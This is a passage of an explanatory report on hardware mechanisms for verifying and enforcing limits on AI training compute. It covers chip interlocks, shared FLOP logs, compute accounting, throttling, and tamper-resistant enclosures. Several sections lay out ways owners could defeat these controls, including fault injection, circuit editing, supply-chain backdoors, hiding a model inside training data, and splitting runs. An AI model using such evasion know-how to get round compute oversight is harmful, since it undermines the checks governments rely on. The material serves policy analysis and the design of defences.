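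Monitoring only the data entering and leaving the chip makes the design easier to adapt to new chips, and chipmakers would have to disclose less about how their products work. But this traffic alone does not show how much arithmetic the chip performed between receiving data and sending results. To count FLOP, the guarantee processor would also need the chip's performance counters, its power use or some other measurement.

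An interlock close to the chip has to handle much more data. Petrie and Aarne give these figures for an H100:

| Position of the interlock | Data it would have to handle |
|---|---|
| Between the chip and its main memory | About 3,000 gigabytes per second |
| On the NVLink connections to nearby chips | 900 gigabytes per second |
| On the route to the wider network | 128 gigabytes per second |

For a project without a chipmaker's help, Petrie and Aarne favor the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Modern network cards have programmable processors and encryption circuits. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 handles up to 100 gigabytes per second, and some cards can read an AI chip's memory directly. Data center operators can also replace the cards. Amazon was installing its own in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, and it already uses network cards to isolate its cloud customers from each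 other.

However, NVLink traffic does not pass through the network card, so the black box and its enclosure would have to contain a whole server or rack instead of one chip, and data could enter or leave only through the network card. This matters little for very large training runs, because a rack of 72 Blackwell chips would need more than four years to reach 10^25 FLOP by itself at 40% utilization.

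Reading the AI chip's memory from the network card is less reliable than monitoring the traffic, because the data passes through other components, where a sophisticated owner might alter it. In April 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing mode also blocked other companies' devices from reading the memory, so Nvidia might have had to change that mode. Large cloud companies have built their own network hardware, which would be costly to replace.

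### Four ways to add the controls

A guarantee processor and interlock are one way to implement flexHEGs. Petrie and Aarne compare four approaches, which differ mainly in how much existing hardware they would change.

| Route | What changes | Speed | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Programs on the server's main processor record and check jobs | Fastest | Can prove what ran, but cannot stop the owner from running something else |
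| Firmware | Processors already in the server get new signed code | 2–4 years for a full system if integration is easy | Limited by the protections already in the hardware |
| Retrofitted hardware | Engineers add a guarantee processor and enclosure to existing equipment | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Stronger with a good enclosure, but easier to separate from the chip than built-in parts |
| Integrated hardware | The chipmaker builds the guarantee processor into new products | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier | Strongest, because signals can stay inside the chip |

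The companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security were working on the software route in 2025. In EQTY Lab's system, security keys in the server's processors sign a record of the software that the machine loads first. A temporary key then signs the data and code that the machine loads later. An auditor with the full logs can check that the training happened as the developer described. Petrie and Aarne think this may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat the checks. A foreign government with unlimited physical access to the machines would be much harder to guard against.

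The firmware approach could use small processors already inside AI chips. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 on each GPU, and one group has full access to the chip's memory controllers. Their position makes them hard to tamper with and gives them access to good data. But Nvidia would have to sign the new firmware, and outside auditors would struggle to confirm how it behaved on a proprietary chip.

Retrofitting could extend the guarantees to chips a country already owns, including older models bought before export controls tightened. Engineers could replace the network card, plug a guarantee processor into a spare slot, or replace the module that manages the server. That module would be easier to swap without disrupting a job, but it isn't on the main data path, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings.

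Building the guarantee processor into the chip would also make it harder to divert chips before a factory added the controls. If the controls were spread throughout the chip, though, outsiders could not easily audit them. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping them in a separate block with a public design.

### Could any of this be ready by 2027?

Petrie and Aarne set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027. Companies planned huge data centers for 2025 to 2030, and much of that hardware could still be in use when a treaty needed it. Integrated hardware had little chance of meeting the goal. Petrie and Aarne allow 1 to 4 years to add the feature to all leading chip designs. They then use an estimate from Epoch AI that the previous generation takes another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier development:

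1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years, and 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years

If manufacturers had started work when the report appeared in April 2025, integrated flexHEGs would have displaced older chips between about the end of 2028 and early 2033. Starting in December 2026 would move those dates to the second half of 2030 and late 2034. The wait would be longer if the total supply of chips grew more slowly, because older chips would make up a larger share of it.

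The 2027 goal therefore depended on new firmware or retrofitted parts. A project that started in April 2025 and met no serious integration problems could have finished between spring 2027 and spring 2029. One that started in December 2026 would finish no earlier than the end of 2028. The overview expresses hope that AI programming tools will make it cheaper to keep the checking software up to date, but such tools would do less to reduce the years needed to manufacture hardware and replace old chips.

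Petrie and Aarne put the cost of a major outside project at $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the enclosure, the guarantee processor, the system for recording computations and the automated checks total about 42 to 92 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. They roughly guess that flexHEGs could add 1% to 2% to a data center's costs without becoming a significant burden in typical conditions, 5% if regulations required them and 20% with high-level support.

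### What funders have paid for and engineers have built

The known funding calls were small by comparison. In 2024, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson provided money for a grant round devoted entirely to flexHEGs, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). The fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) estimated that the round would distribute $1 million to $4 million. In its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, Longview Philanthropy expected to award another $2 million to $10 million, but for a wider range of projects, including location verification and secure bandwidth limiters. The two maximums add up to $14 million, near the bottom of Petrie and Aarne's estimate for flexHEGs alone.

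The overview expressed hope that commercial demand would pay for some of the development. AI companies want to protect their models from theft, and the export framework that the Commerce Department later dropped would have required strict security at some foreign data centers. Without that requirement, the companies' own security needs are the main commercial motive.

Engineers have built some early prototypes. In their 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues describe an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, mostly for the AI processor. The team wanted to give other researchers a starting point and did not intend the device to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne also mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail. An owner would struggle to falsify these measurements without altering the hardware, but a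 power sensor by itself cannot block a job.

The nonprofit OpenMined has used existing confidential computing to prototype a test in which the model's developer and the evaluator keep their secrets from each other. The prototype is evidence that private verification can work, but it does not test the interlock or the enclosure, which a flexHEG would need to enforce a rule against the owner.

In April 2026, Ansari found that nobody had fabricated the flexHEG architecture or tested it against physical attacks. The survey covers 20 mechanisms, with seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Eight are already deployable in at least some form, including cloud billing records, power monitoring, inspections and export controls, and none of the eight requires a new chip feature. Ansari classifies verifiable claims from flexHEGs as "requires R&D", along with most of the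 other technical tools that Ansari considers best suited to a treaty.

Ansari argues that, compared with Petrie's thousands of security blocks, a flexHEG lets engineers concentrate their defenses on one enclosure but makes the guarantee processor inside a single point of failure. Ansari also considers it an open question how much passing all of a chip's traffic through that processor would slow the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting NVLink traffic would take about 3% of an H100's computing power, but that covers only part of the slowdown. Ansari would use the counters in existing chips for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and save flexHEGs for international agreements.

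Ansari expects the most important mechanisms to take six to eight years or more, counting from April 2026, so they would arrive in 2032 to 2034 or later. Governments can require such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. In Ansari's two scenarios, that leverage weakens by about 2032 or 2036. In the earlier scenario, the technology would arrive just as governments were losing the power to require it. These dates are rough, but they are a reason to prefer designs that can be added to existing hardware.

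### Slowing a chip by degrees

Most of these designs either allow a job or block it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and two Princeton colleagues, July 2026) proposes slowing AI work in steps when a system might be dangerous, because a full shutdown would also stop harmless work. Slowing the system would give people time to investigate.

Their controls restrict the chip's access to data without changing its arithmetic circuits. Three act on the L2 cache, fast memory that the whole chip uses. The fourth acts on shared memory, a smaller store inside each computing unit. The table gives the loss of speed at the strongest setting tested, separately for reading a prompt and writing the answer.

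| Control | Loss when reading a prompt | Loss when writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache cut to one-eighth of its size | 80% | 3% |
| L2 cache delay increased eightfold | 3% | 80% |
| L2 cache response rate cut to one-eighth | 66% | 19% |
| Shared memory access cut to one-eighth | 63% | 17% |

The chip would therefore need more than one control to slow both kinds of work. Each control would add no more than about 10,700 one-bit storage elements, a tiny amount on a chip with billions of transistors. All of them took full effect within 80,000 clock cycles, or about 57 millionths of a second on the modeled chip. Six ordinary programs, including scientific and graphics software, generally slowed much less than the AI work, except for a simulation program that also relied heavily on shared memory.

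All these results come from a simulated Nvidia A100 running parts of language models that were already trained. Ma and Forzani did not test training itself. Training also depends on multiplying large grids of numbers, so it would probably respond more like reading a prompt, but this is a guess.

They also assume that nobody can alter the chip, and they leave it to others to detect dangerous work and send the signal to slow down. An owner could block that signal, as with any stop command. The controls would work better against an owner as a penalty for an expired license, slowing the chip further each day until the owner renewed it. As with RAND's 1% limit, an owner with a very large number of chips could keep training. After an 80% loss of speed, 100,000 chips could still reach 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks.

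## Can chips measure and stop a single training run?

A cap on the size of a training run limits the total computation across all its chips, which no single chip can measure. A chip multiplies grids of numbers both to help train a model and to answer a chatbot user's question, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls large training runs hard to distinguish from other AI work at the chip level. If the 100,000-chip cluster from earlier examples trained a model with 10^25 FLOP, each chip would perform only 10^20 FLOP, which takes about 2.9 days at 40% utilization.

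Capping each chip separately therefore doesn't work. To keep that cluster below 10^25 FLOP, every chip would have to halt after less than three days of any kind of work. Under a looser limit, a developer could split a large run into pieces that each stayed within it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges this weakness in its own proposal for FLOP caps. The chips have to combine their counts, and someone has to decide which computations belong to the same run.

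### What counts as one run?

The EU AI Act's explanatory text says that computation counts toward a model's training total if it comes from activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before release, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. But *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which quotes that passage, found no standard method for measuring the total.

Guidance differs on how to count computation in distillation, where a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This takes far less computation than reaching the same ability from scratch. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025), guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, leaves out the computation used to train the teacher, while draft guidelines from the European Commission include it.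 The paper supports the Commission's approach and gives DeepSeek-V3 as an example. That model's widely quoted budget of $6 million does not cover the training of R1, another DeepSeek model that served as a teacher.

A chip cannot judge what an activity is intended for, so a hardware rule needs a definition based on cause and effect. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) supplies one. A computation counts toward a model if changing its result could have changed the model. The same test applies to any AI system that produced the model's training data, and so on back, until a point where a person significantly changed the material. One run is then all the computation that could have affected the final weights. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, this would mean the following:

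- A developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, saves it, and resumes a month later with another 5 × 10^24. This is one run of 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the cap.
- Fine-tuning adds to the original model's total. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest a more lenient rule for US law, which would count fine-tuning only if it exceeded 15% of the original training. Around that level, they found, it improves a model's general performance by about 2%.
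- Merging combines the weights of several models. It needs little computation itself. In *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* (2024), an optimized merge took at most a tenth as much as one round of fine-tuning. But the merged model inherits the computation behind all its parents. If two parents each added 10^24 FLOP to the same base model of 7 × 10^24, the total is 9 × 10^24, because the base counts only once.
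- A student trained with 10^24 FLOP on the outputs of a 9.5 × 10^24 teacher has a total of 1.05 × 10^25, also over the cap.

Under this strict definition, anyone who fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B, even briefly, would exceed the cap, because Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train it. Casper and colleagues would exempt resources that anyone can obtain for free, partly because they are often poorly documented. A developer could exploit this exemption by publishing a half-trained model and then continuing to train it with the count reset to zero. The researchers therefore suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer had released in, for example, the previous six months.

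### Adding up the counts without counting twice

Petrie and Aarne describe how chips with flexHEGs could keep such a total among themselves. Their method uses the interlock, through which all of a chip's outside data passes:

1. Every chip in the cluster powers off for long enough to clear its memory, then powers on again. No results from an earlier job remain.
2. The interlock generates a new session ID for its chip and sets that ID's FLOP count to zero. The count rises as the chip works.
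3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock first sends its entire log. The log lists every session that could have contributed to the data, with a FLOP count for each.
4. The receiving interlock reads the log before it accepts the data. It adds any new sessions to its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The sum of a chip's log is an upper bound on the computation that went into the data the chip holds. To enforce a cap, the guarantee processor would block any merging or further processing that would take this sum past the limit.

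Petrie and Aarne use an example to explain why the log needs a separate entry for each source. Chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips had performed only 3,000 between them. With separate entries, B reports 2,000 for A and 1,000 for itself. A has already logged its own 2,000, so it adds only B's 1,000 and gets the correct total of 3,000.

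In a real cluster the error would be much worse. If two chips kept adding each other's running totals, each total would roughly double at every exchange. With an exchange every six seconds, as in Llama's training, the totals would pass 10^25 within about four minutes.

The log itself is small. Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session ID, 12 bytes for the count and one bit for the type of source:

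1,000,000 sources × about 28 bytes ≈ 28 megabytes

Petrie and Aarne round this to 30 megabytes, which a typical network port could send in less than a millisecond. They consider it insignificant beside the gigabytes that chips usually exchange, which is true when chips exchange gradients. But chips that share the work of a single layer exchange much smaller messages many times a second, and sending a 30-megabyte log before each one would slow them badly. One remedy is to summarize the counts of whole groups of chips. If one interlock guarded each 72-chip rack, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need only about 1,400 entries, or 40 kilobytes.

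A full record of what the chips did would be far larger. Petrie and Aarne estimate that describing every operation would take about 10 kilobytes per second per chip, or 1 gigabyte per second for 100,000 chips. No single device could store that for long, so enforcing most other rules about a large job would require splitting the checking across the chips.

Chips often start sending a result before they have finished computing it, so the log could be out of date by the time the last data leaves. To prevent this, the interlock would report a slightly higher count in advance and stop the transfer if the chip reached that count. It would also hold back incoming data until the transfer ended. The overcount does not build up, because receivers keep the highest count instead of adding counts.

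The method works as well over slow links as over fast ones, because a group's work enters the others' logs whenever the group shares an update. But the total omits computation that produces no message. If a chip spends a day on failed attempts to write training examples and sends nothing, no other chip's log includes that day's work. Casper and colleagues would count such abandoned work.

The least certain part is the count of computation on each chip, which the interlock cannot get from data traffic alone. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) took measurements on Nvidia A100s and found that power readings alone give only a loose bound on how much computation a chip could have done, though further checks can narrow the range.

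### Data from outside

Training text, images and users' messages come from machines without interlocks, so they arrive with no log. A developer could therefore train a model almost to the cap, save it, and load it into freshly restarted chips as if it were training data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a monitoring system cannot assume a cluster's inputs are what they appear to be, because an owner could encode a model inside harmless-looking files.

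Petrie and Aarne would therefore treat all outside data as a possible source of hidden computation. The interlock would calculate a hash of each batch, a short fingerprint that changes if the batch changes at all, and log it with the amount of data. The owner could then clear the batch in one of two ways.

The first is an audit, in which an auditor inspects the data, perhaps by checking the sources of a random sample, and signs a statement that people produced it. The hash proves that the auditor and the chip received the same data. But much of the text on the web now comes from AI models, so an auditor could rarely sign such a statement for a whole collection. A workable rule would probably need something like the exemption for free resources.

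The other is a delay. The owner shows that the data already existed some months ago, for example because its hash appears in an old entry of a public blockchain. The data might still contain an earlier model, but the developer would have had to wait before using it. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a 10^26 FLOP cap and a three-month delay. A developer who wanted to reach 10^27 would have to divide the work into ten parts:

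10^27 ÷ 10^26 = 10 parts, and 10 × 3 months = 30 months

This counts only the waiting time. The example cluster of 100,000 chips would also need about 29 days of computing for each part, so the whole run would take more than three years instead of nine and a half months.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a delay of a few seconds might be enough to hinder a developer who tried to run the parts at the same time on separate clusters. That is plausible if the clusters exchange gradients at every step, but low-communication training would lose almost no time. The longer delay would therefore have to apply to nearly all outside data, which would rule out training on recent news or live feedback from users unless someone audited it.

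Chips that serve users cannot wait months for each question to be cleared. Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of data in without an audit or a long delay, and log them so that they could not add up to a large amount. The allowance would have to be small, because a group of 128 chips answering questions at the rate in the earlier Llama example takes in about 7 gigabytes of text a day, which is enough to hold three of Covenant-72B's compressed updates. A busy service would soon use up a small allowance, and might have to restart its chips regularly to begin a new log.

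### Less precise methods

Without a shared FLOP log, an authority would have to rely more on what the developer says. It could treat each license as a compute budget and add up an owner's budgets, but it would still need evidence of how much of that compute went into one model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests renewing a license only if samples of the chip's memory match the owner's register of declared work.

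An authority could also approve each run before it starts, but it would have to rely on the developer's description of the job. Petrie and Aarne point out that a developer could claim to use 20% of a data center for training and 80% for serving users while using all of it for one run. A developer could also present successive parts of one run as unrelated projects. If several governments had to sign each approval, they would need a procedure for when one of them failed to reply. Ansari found no prototype of such a system and rates it speculative.

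Compute accounting, in which owners show how their chips' time was used to rule out a secret run, could also work without flexHEGs. Inspectors count the chips to establish the total, and the owner provides evidence of what each job was and how many chip-hours it used. The table shows how much of the 100,000-chip cluster's time the owner would have to explain to rule out a secret run of 10^25 FLOP, assuming 40% utilization throughout.

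| Period | Cluster's total computation | Share the owner must explain |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP | 90.4% |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 96.8% |
| 1 year | 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP | 99.2% |

The requirement becomes stricter over time because a developer can save a secret run and resume it later, so small amounts of unexplained computation add up. Explained jobs can also hide some computation. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10^25 FLOP in theory might take 1.5 × 10^25 in practice. An owner who falsely claimed this repetition could hide 5 × 10^24 FLOP in a single declared job, which is half of what the forbidden run needs.

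Inspectors could check declared jobs by re-running short segments in a data center that both sides trust. They would need access to code that governments or companies may consider highly secret. Checking is easier within one country, where a cloud company can act as the inspector. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that providers already have enough data to estimate how much computation a customer's job uses and whether it is training. In most cases, providers could not verify further details without seeing the customer's code or data.

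### What an accurate count would miss

Even if every flexHEG chip counted computation perfectly, a developer could still take a finished model to chips without the system and continue training it there, or merge it with other models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes it as somewhat unlikely that this would add more ability than a tenfold increase in computation would, and suggests conservative thresholds for which models may leave the controlled chips unencrypted. For example, if 10^25 FLOP were the level of concern, a regulator might release only models below 10^24 FLOP.

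The size of this problem depends on the number of uncontrolled chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that governments could exempt gaming GPUs, although the best ones are not dramatically weaker than data center chips. A single buyer would struggle to collect enough of them for a very large cluster without being noticed. Recalling cards consumers already own would be impractical, so the rules would still not cover small-scale training.

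Modular systems are harder to deal with. A developer could train ten separate models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, each specializing in a different subject, and add a simple program that sends each question to the right one. Training the whole system would take 9 × 10^25 FLOP, but the models would never exchange gradients or merge their weights, so no chip's log would pass 10^25. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that regulators could look for many similar runs at the same time, or that chips could require an authenticated connection to a human user, so that a developer could not secretly pass questions between models. The report also says that small specialists would probably be less capable than one large model, but presents this as an intuition, without test results.

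The log would also raise false alarms, because it doesn't measure how much one model influenced another. A model trained on only a thousand sentences from a teacher near the cap would have the teacher's full count added to its own. A company that used each of its models to help write training data for the next would reach the cap after four generations, even if each model took only a quarter of it. Auditors could grant exceptions, but they would then have to decide how much influence is too much, a judgment the hardware rule was meant to avoid.

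Petrie and Aarne also consider software that scans for patterns typical of forbidden work. It could flag a permitted job as forbidden, and the developer might not want to reveal the job to prove it was permitted. They suggest the developer could instead submit a harmless job that triggers the same alarm. The software could also miss violations. An owner who didn't fear detection could keep altering a forbidden job until it passed, but a more cautious owner would worry that inspectors might re-examine old records with better software.

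A fixed cap also becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP three years from now would match one that takes 8 × 10^25 today. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that an expert panel lower the cap whenever a model reaches a known score on a broad set of tests with less computation than before. Updatable chips could receive the new cap quickly. But each reduction would subject more ordinary users to the rule and make uncontrolled chips a bigger concern, because it would take fewer chips to reach the cap. At a cap of 10^23 FLOP, 100 chips could reach it in 29 days.

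Developers can also shift computation from training to use by letting a model work longer on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer can usually replace about 99% of the training computation. On the tasks where this holds, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could match one trained with 10^27. A cap on training would not count the extra computation used to produce answers.

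### Which parts exist?

No one has demonstrated the whole process, and the shared log exists only as a written design.

| Step | Closest working example | Still to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Counting one chip's operations | Performance counters on the H100 | A count that the owner cannot falsify |
| Passing FLOP logs between chips | None | That it works at the speed of a training cluster |
| Checking the age of outside data | Hashes and public timestamps, which are common in other software | A chip that refuses data without them |
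| Halting a run at the cap | None | A halt that works across a cluster |
| Telling training from other work | Classifiers that reached 95% accuracy on ten types of model | Accuracy when the owner disguises the work |
| Re-running parts of a declared job | Research methods that replay segments of training | A secure and efficient version for the largest runs |

The classifier result comes from Ansari's survey and applies to data centers whose operators cooperate. Ansari rates proof of training as needing research and development.

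In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They assume that algorithms will improve quickly and that developers can train across many sites with little loss. Their estimate is for verification, which needs less physical protection than halting a run.

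## How hard is it to defeat the controls with the chip in hand?

A license check or a FLOP log can restrain a chip's owner only if the owner cannot alter the circuits that run it. Most work on chip security, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, aims to protect a chip's user from outsiders who want to steal data. Here the user may be the attacker, with the chip on a workbench and months to study it.

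### Who would attack, and how many chips would they need?

The defenses a chip needs depend on how much an attacker can spend and whether the attacker minds getting caught.

- An ordinary owner, such as an AI company under domestic law, would want to stay hidden. Any employee might report the scheme, so only a few could know about it. Petrie and Aarne compare this with Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped alter cars to pass emissions tests. If inspectors made random visits, the company could tamper visibly with only as many chips as it could plausibly report lost.
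- A covert project might have about $1 billion and a team of hardware experts. Petrie treats a non-state group of this kind as the main threat to his security blocks, and aims to stop it from unlocking 10,000 chips or more.
- A state acting openly has already decided to break its commitments. It could assign thousands of specialists to the problem, and inspections would not deter it.

A state that cheats in secret falls between the last two. It might have hundreds of people working on the attack, but it would still have to hide the work from inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies.

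The number of unlocked chips matters a great deal for a limit on training. One unlocked chip from the earlier examples would need almost 800 years to reach the European threshold, while 10,000 would need about a month.

### One break or ten thousand

The cost of unlocking a group of chips has two parts:

total cost = cost of developing the attack + number of chips × cost per chip

Suppose, using invented figures, that one team spends $100 million finding a firmware flaw and can then use a program to unlock any chip for almost nothing. Another team spends $10 million learning to alter the chip's circuits, then $50,000 on laboratory work for each chip. The second method costs less for a few chips but more for thousands.

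| Chips unlocked | Firmware flaw | Laboratory work on each chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | About $10 million |
| 10,000 | $100 million, or $10,000 each | $510 million, or $51,000 each |
| 100,000 | $100 million, or $1,000 each | $5.01 billion, or $50,100 each |

The laboratory attack is ten times cheaper for a single chip and five times more expensive for 10,000. When researchers break one chip, we therefore learn little about whether a training limit would hold unless we also know what it would cost to break the next one. A single compromised device matters more for theft, because it may be enough to steal a model's weights.

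A $1 billion project that needs 10,000 chips could afford the laboratory attack if every chip survived it. Buying the chips at $30,000 each would leave $700 million, which is enough for the laboratory work. If the work destroyed half the chips, the project would have to buy 20,000 to end up with 10,000 working ones. The chips would then cost $600 million and the laboratory work another $1 billion, which is $600 million more than the project has.

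An attacker might also run out of time. If each chip occupied one machine for a week, 10,000 chips would keep 192 machines busy for a year. The abstract of a talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, warns that common protections have limits when attackers have unlimited time to study the hardware. But AI chips lose value quickly, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that this, together with fixes in each new generation, would force attackers to keep starting over.

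Physical modification can be quick. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centers. Converting a card is much easier than changing the circuits inside a chip, but the example suggests that modifying thousands of units is not a major obstacle once the change is routine.

### Ways in

| Attack | What the attacker does | Is the work repeated for each chip? | Main defenses |
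|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Exploits a mistake in the firmware or the rules | Hardly | Signed firmware, small and well-checked programs, updates |
| Induced faults | Disturbs the chip so that it misjudges a check | Yes, though equipment could automate some of it | Repeated checks, random timing, fault detectors |
| Circuit editing | Changes connections inside a finished chip | Yes, and slowly | Very small features, duplicate circuits, an enclosure |
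| Extracting secrets | Reads keys directly or infers them from signals such as power use | Only if every chip has its own key | Unique keys, or no secret on the chip |
| Supply-chain changes | Alters the design or parts before delivery | No | Audits, imaging of sample chips, several manufacturers |

Software flaws are the most likely route for an ordinary owner, since they leave no marks on the hardware and the owner can plausibly deny knowing about them. Ansari thinks existing techniques, such as secure boot, can in principle defend against commercial attackers. The H100 has such features, but chipmakers designed them to isolate cloud customers from one another, and according to the RAND report they do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack.

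An attacker can bypass a check that has no software flaw by inducing a fault in the hardware. A brief disturbance to the power supply, or a laser pulse, can make a circuit produce the wrong answer at a critical moment. Petrie and Aarne call this the most common kind of physical attack on secure boot. They cite an account of a laser attack that used low-budget equipment on the RP2350, a small Raspberry Pi processor, in a public hacking challenge. An AI chip is far more complicated, but a single check at startup would be open to the same kind of attack, which is one reason Petrie proposes thousands of security blocks.

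Circuit editing uses a focused ion beam to cut or add microscopic connections in a chip. Petrie notes that features on leading AI chips are smaller than most common editing tools can resolve. Security blocks would multiply the work. If a chip had 10,000 of them and each edit took an hour, unlocking it would take more than a year. O'Gara and colleagues warn that ion beams and electron microscopes are getting cheaper. Ansari expects state laboratories to be able to edit individual chips but considers editing thousands economically implausible.

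Ansari also doubts that a security block of 40,000 transistors has room for good protection against faults and leaked signals, given how much space such protection takes up on smartcards. This problem seems manageable. Even if the protections tripled the size of each block, 10,000 blocks would take up only 1.5% of an H100. The main version of the block also holds no secret that its power use could reveal, though protecting it against faults would still add design work.

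Ansari worries more about supply-chain changes than about attacks on finished chips, because a backdoor added in the design or at the factory could affect an entire production run. Every chip in that run would contain the evidence, but an inspector would have to recognize it among billions of transistors. Petrie and Aarne point out that a state might help design the hardware for a treaty and could steer the enclosure's design toward a weakness that only that state knew how to exploit.

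No single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker, according to a survey by Ilhan and colleagues cited in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). A later update cannot remove a backdoor added during design or manufacture. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose a system for monitoring a data center that needs no chip trusted by both its operator and the inspectors. The system would record fingerprints of all data entering and leaving the data center, and optical splitters would let the operator see everything sent to the inspectors. Inspectors could use the fingerprints to look for undeclared work, but the system would not make any chip refuse a job.

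### Seals and sensors

An enclosure adds a barrier between the attacker and the chip. A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector quickly see that someone has opened it, but it does not keep anyone out. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the intrusion and acts at once, for example by erasing the chip's keys.

Tamper evidence is the simpler of the two. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use for nuclear material, and data centers usually have cameras already. Some Cold War seals turned out to be breakable. Even so, an owner would struggle to open and reseal thousands of enclosures unnoticed, and inspectors would not have to check them all. Suppose an owner has tampered with 10,000 of 100,000 chips and inspectors examine 50 at random. If tampering always leaves a visible mark, the chance that they miss it is:

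0.9^50 ≈ 0.5%

If the owner tampered with only 100 chips, inspectors would miss them about 95% of the time. That miss rate is acceptable for a limit on large training runs, because 100 chips would need almost eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP. If a state stops admitting inspectors, the enclosure has to be tamper-responsive.

The usual sensor is a mesh, a fine electrical conductor that winds back and forth through the enclosure's walls. Cutting or moving it changes its resistance or capacitance (its ability to store charge), and a monitoring circuit detects the change. Other sensors can detect light, radiation, unusual voltages or rapid changes in temperature. Another method fills the enclosure with radio waves and measures how they reflect, although Petrie and Aarne note that tests on one prototype used only metal probes. Petrie and Aarne propose letting several sensors trigger the response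 independently, so that an attacker could not disable the system at a single point.

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, turns tiny differences between manufactured objects into a secret key and works without constant monitoring. If the key comes from the electrical properties of the enclosure's mesh, damaging the mesh destroys the key, even when the power is off. The key would decrypt something the chip cannot run without, such as its firmware or calibration settings.

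Encrypting the firmware has a serious weakness if all the chips use the same firmware. One employee of the manufacturer could leak an unencrypted copy that works on every chip, so the attacker would no longer have to repeat the work for each one. Deriving the decryption key can also take seconds, which is too slow for attacks that call for a response within milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues describe a design in which the circuit derives the key at startup and then switches to monitoring the enclosure.

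Erasing the keys stops a chip from signing false reports, but the chip may still be able to compute. Disabling it permanently requires something harsher:

- Antifuses are tiny connections that start open and close permanently under high voltage. Thousands of them could leave a chip unusable, but its designers would have to build them in.
- Capacitors inside the enclosure could release a damaging surge of electricity. Engineers could add these to existing products.
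- A thin layer of reactive material on the chip could burn through its circuits. Petrie and Aarne regard this as more experimental.

### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Much of the research on tamper protection concerns smartcards and other low-power devices, but an Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and a rack of 72 would give off 86 kilowatts. If the protective layer lies between the chip and its cooler, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If it surrounds the cooler too, air or liquid has to pass through the wall, and every opening is a possible way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path to the chip. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

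Enclosing a whole rack would be quicker to engineer, since the walls would not have to fit closely around each chip. But it would undo much of the benefit of making attackers repeat their work. With 72 chips in each enclosure, 10,000 chips would need only 139 enclosures. If breaking into each one cost $50,000 and left the chips inside unprotected, the attacker would pay about $7 million, compared with $500 million if each chip had its own enclosure at the same cost to break. A rack enclosure would also need opening more often, since a 72-chip rack would have four or five GPU faults a year at the rate Meta reported for its Llama training.

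A sensor that destroys chips must almost never trigger falsely. If each chip had a 1% chance of a false trigger in a year, a cluster of 100,000 would lose about 1,000 chips annually. At $30,000 each, that would cost $30 million, before counting interrupted jobs. A milder response, such as erasing the keys and returning the chip to the factory, would make false triggers cheaper but leave a real attacker with a working chip to study.

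Like the battery-backed clock described earlier, the sensors need a battery to work when the chip is unpowered, and an attacker might wait for the battery to run down. Treating a low battery as a breach would prevent that, but it would pose the same risk to legitimate owners' chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping chips powered during shipment, much as hauliers keep some goods refrigerated.

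### What the best enclosures have proved

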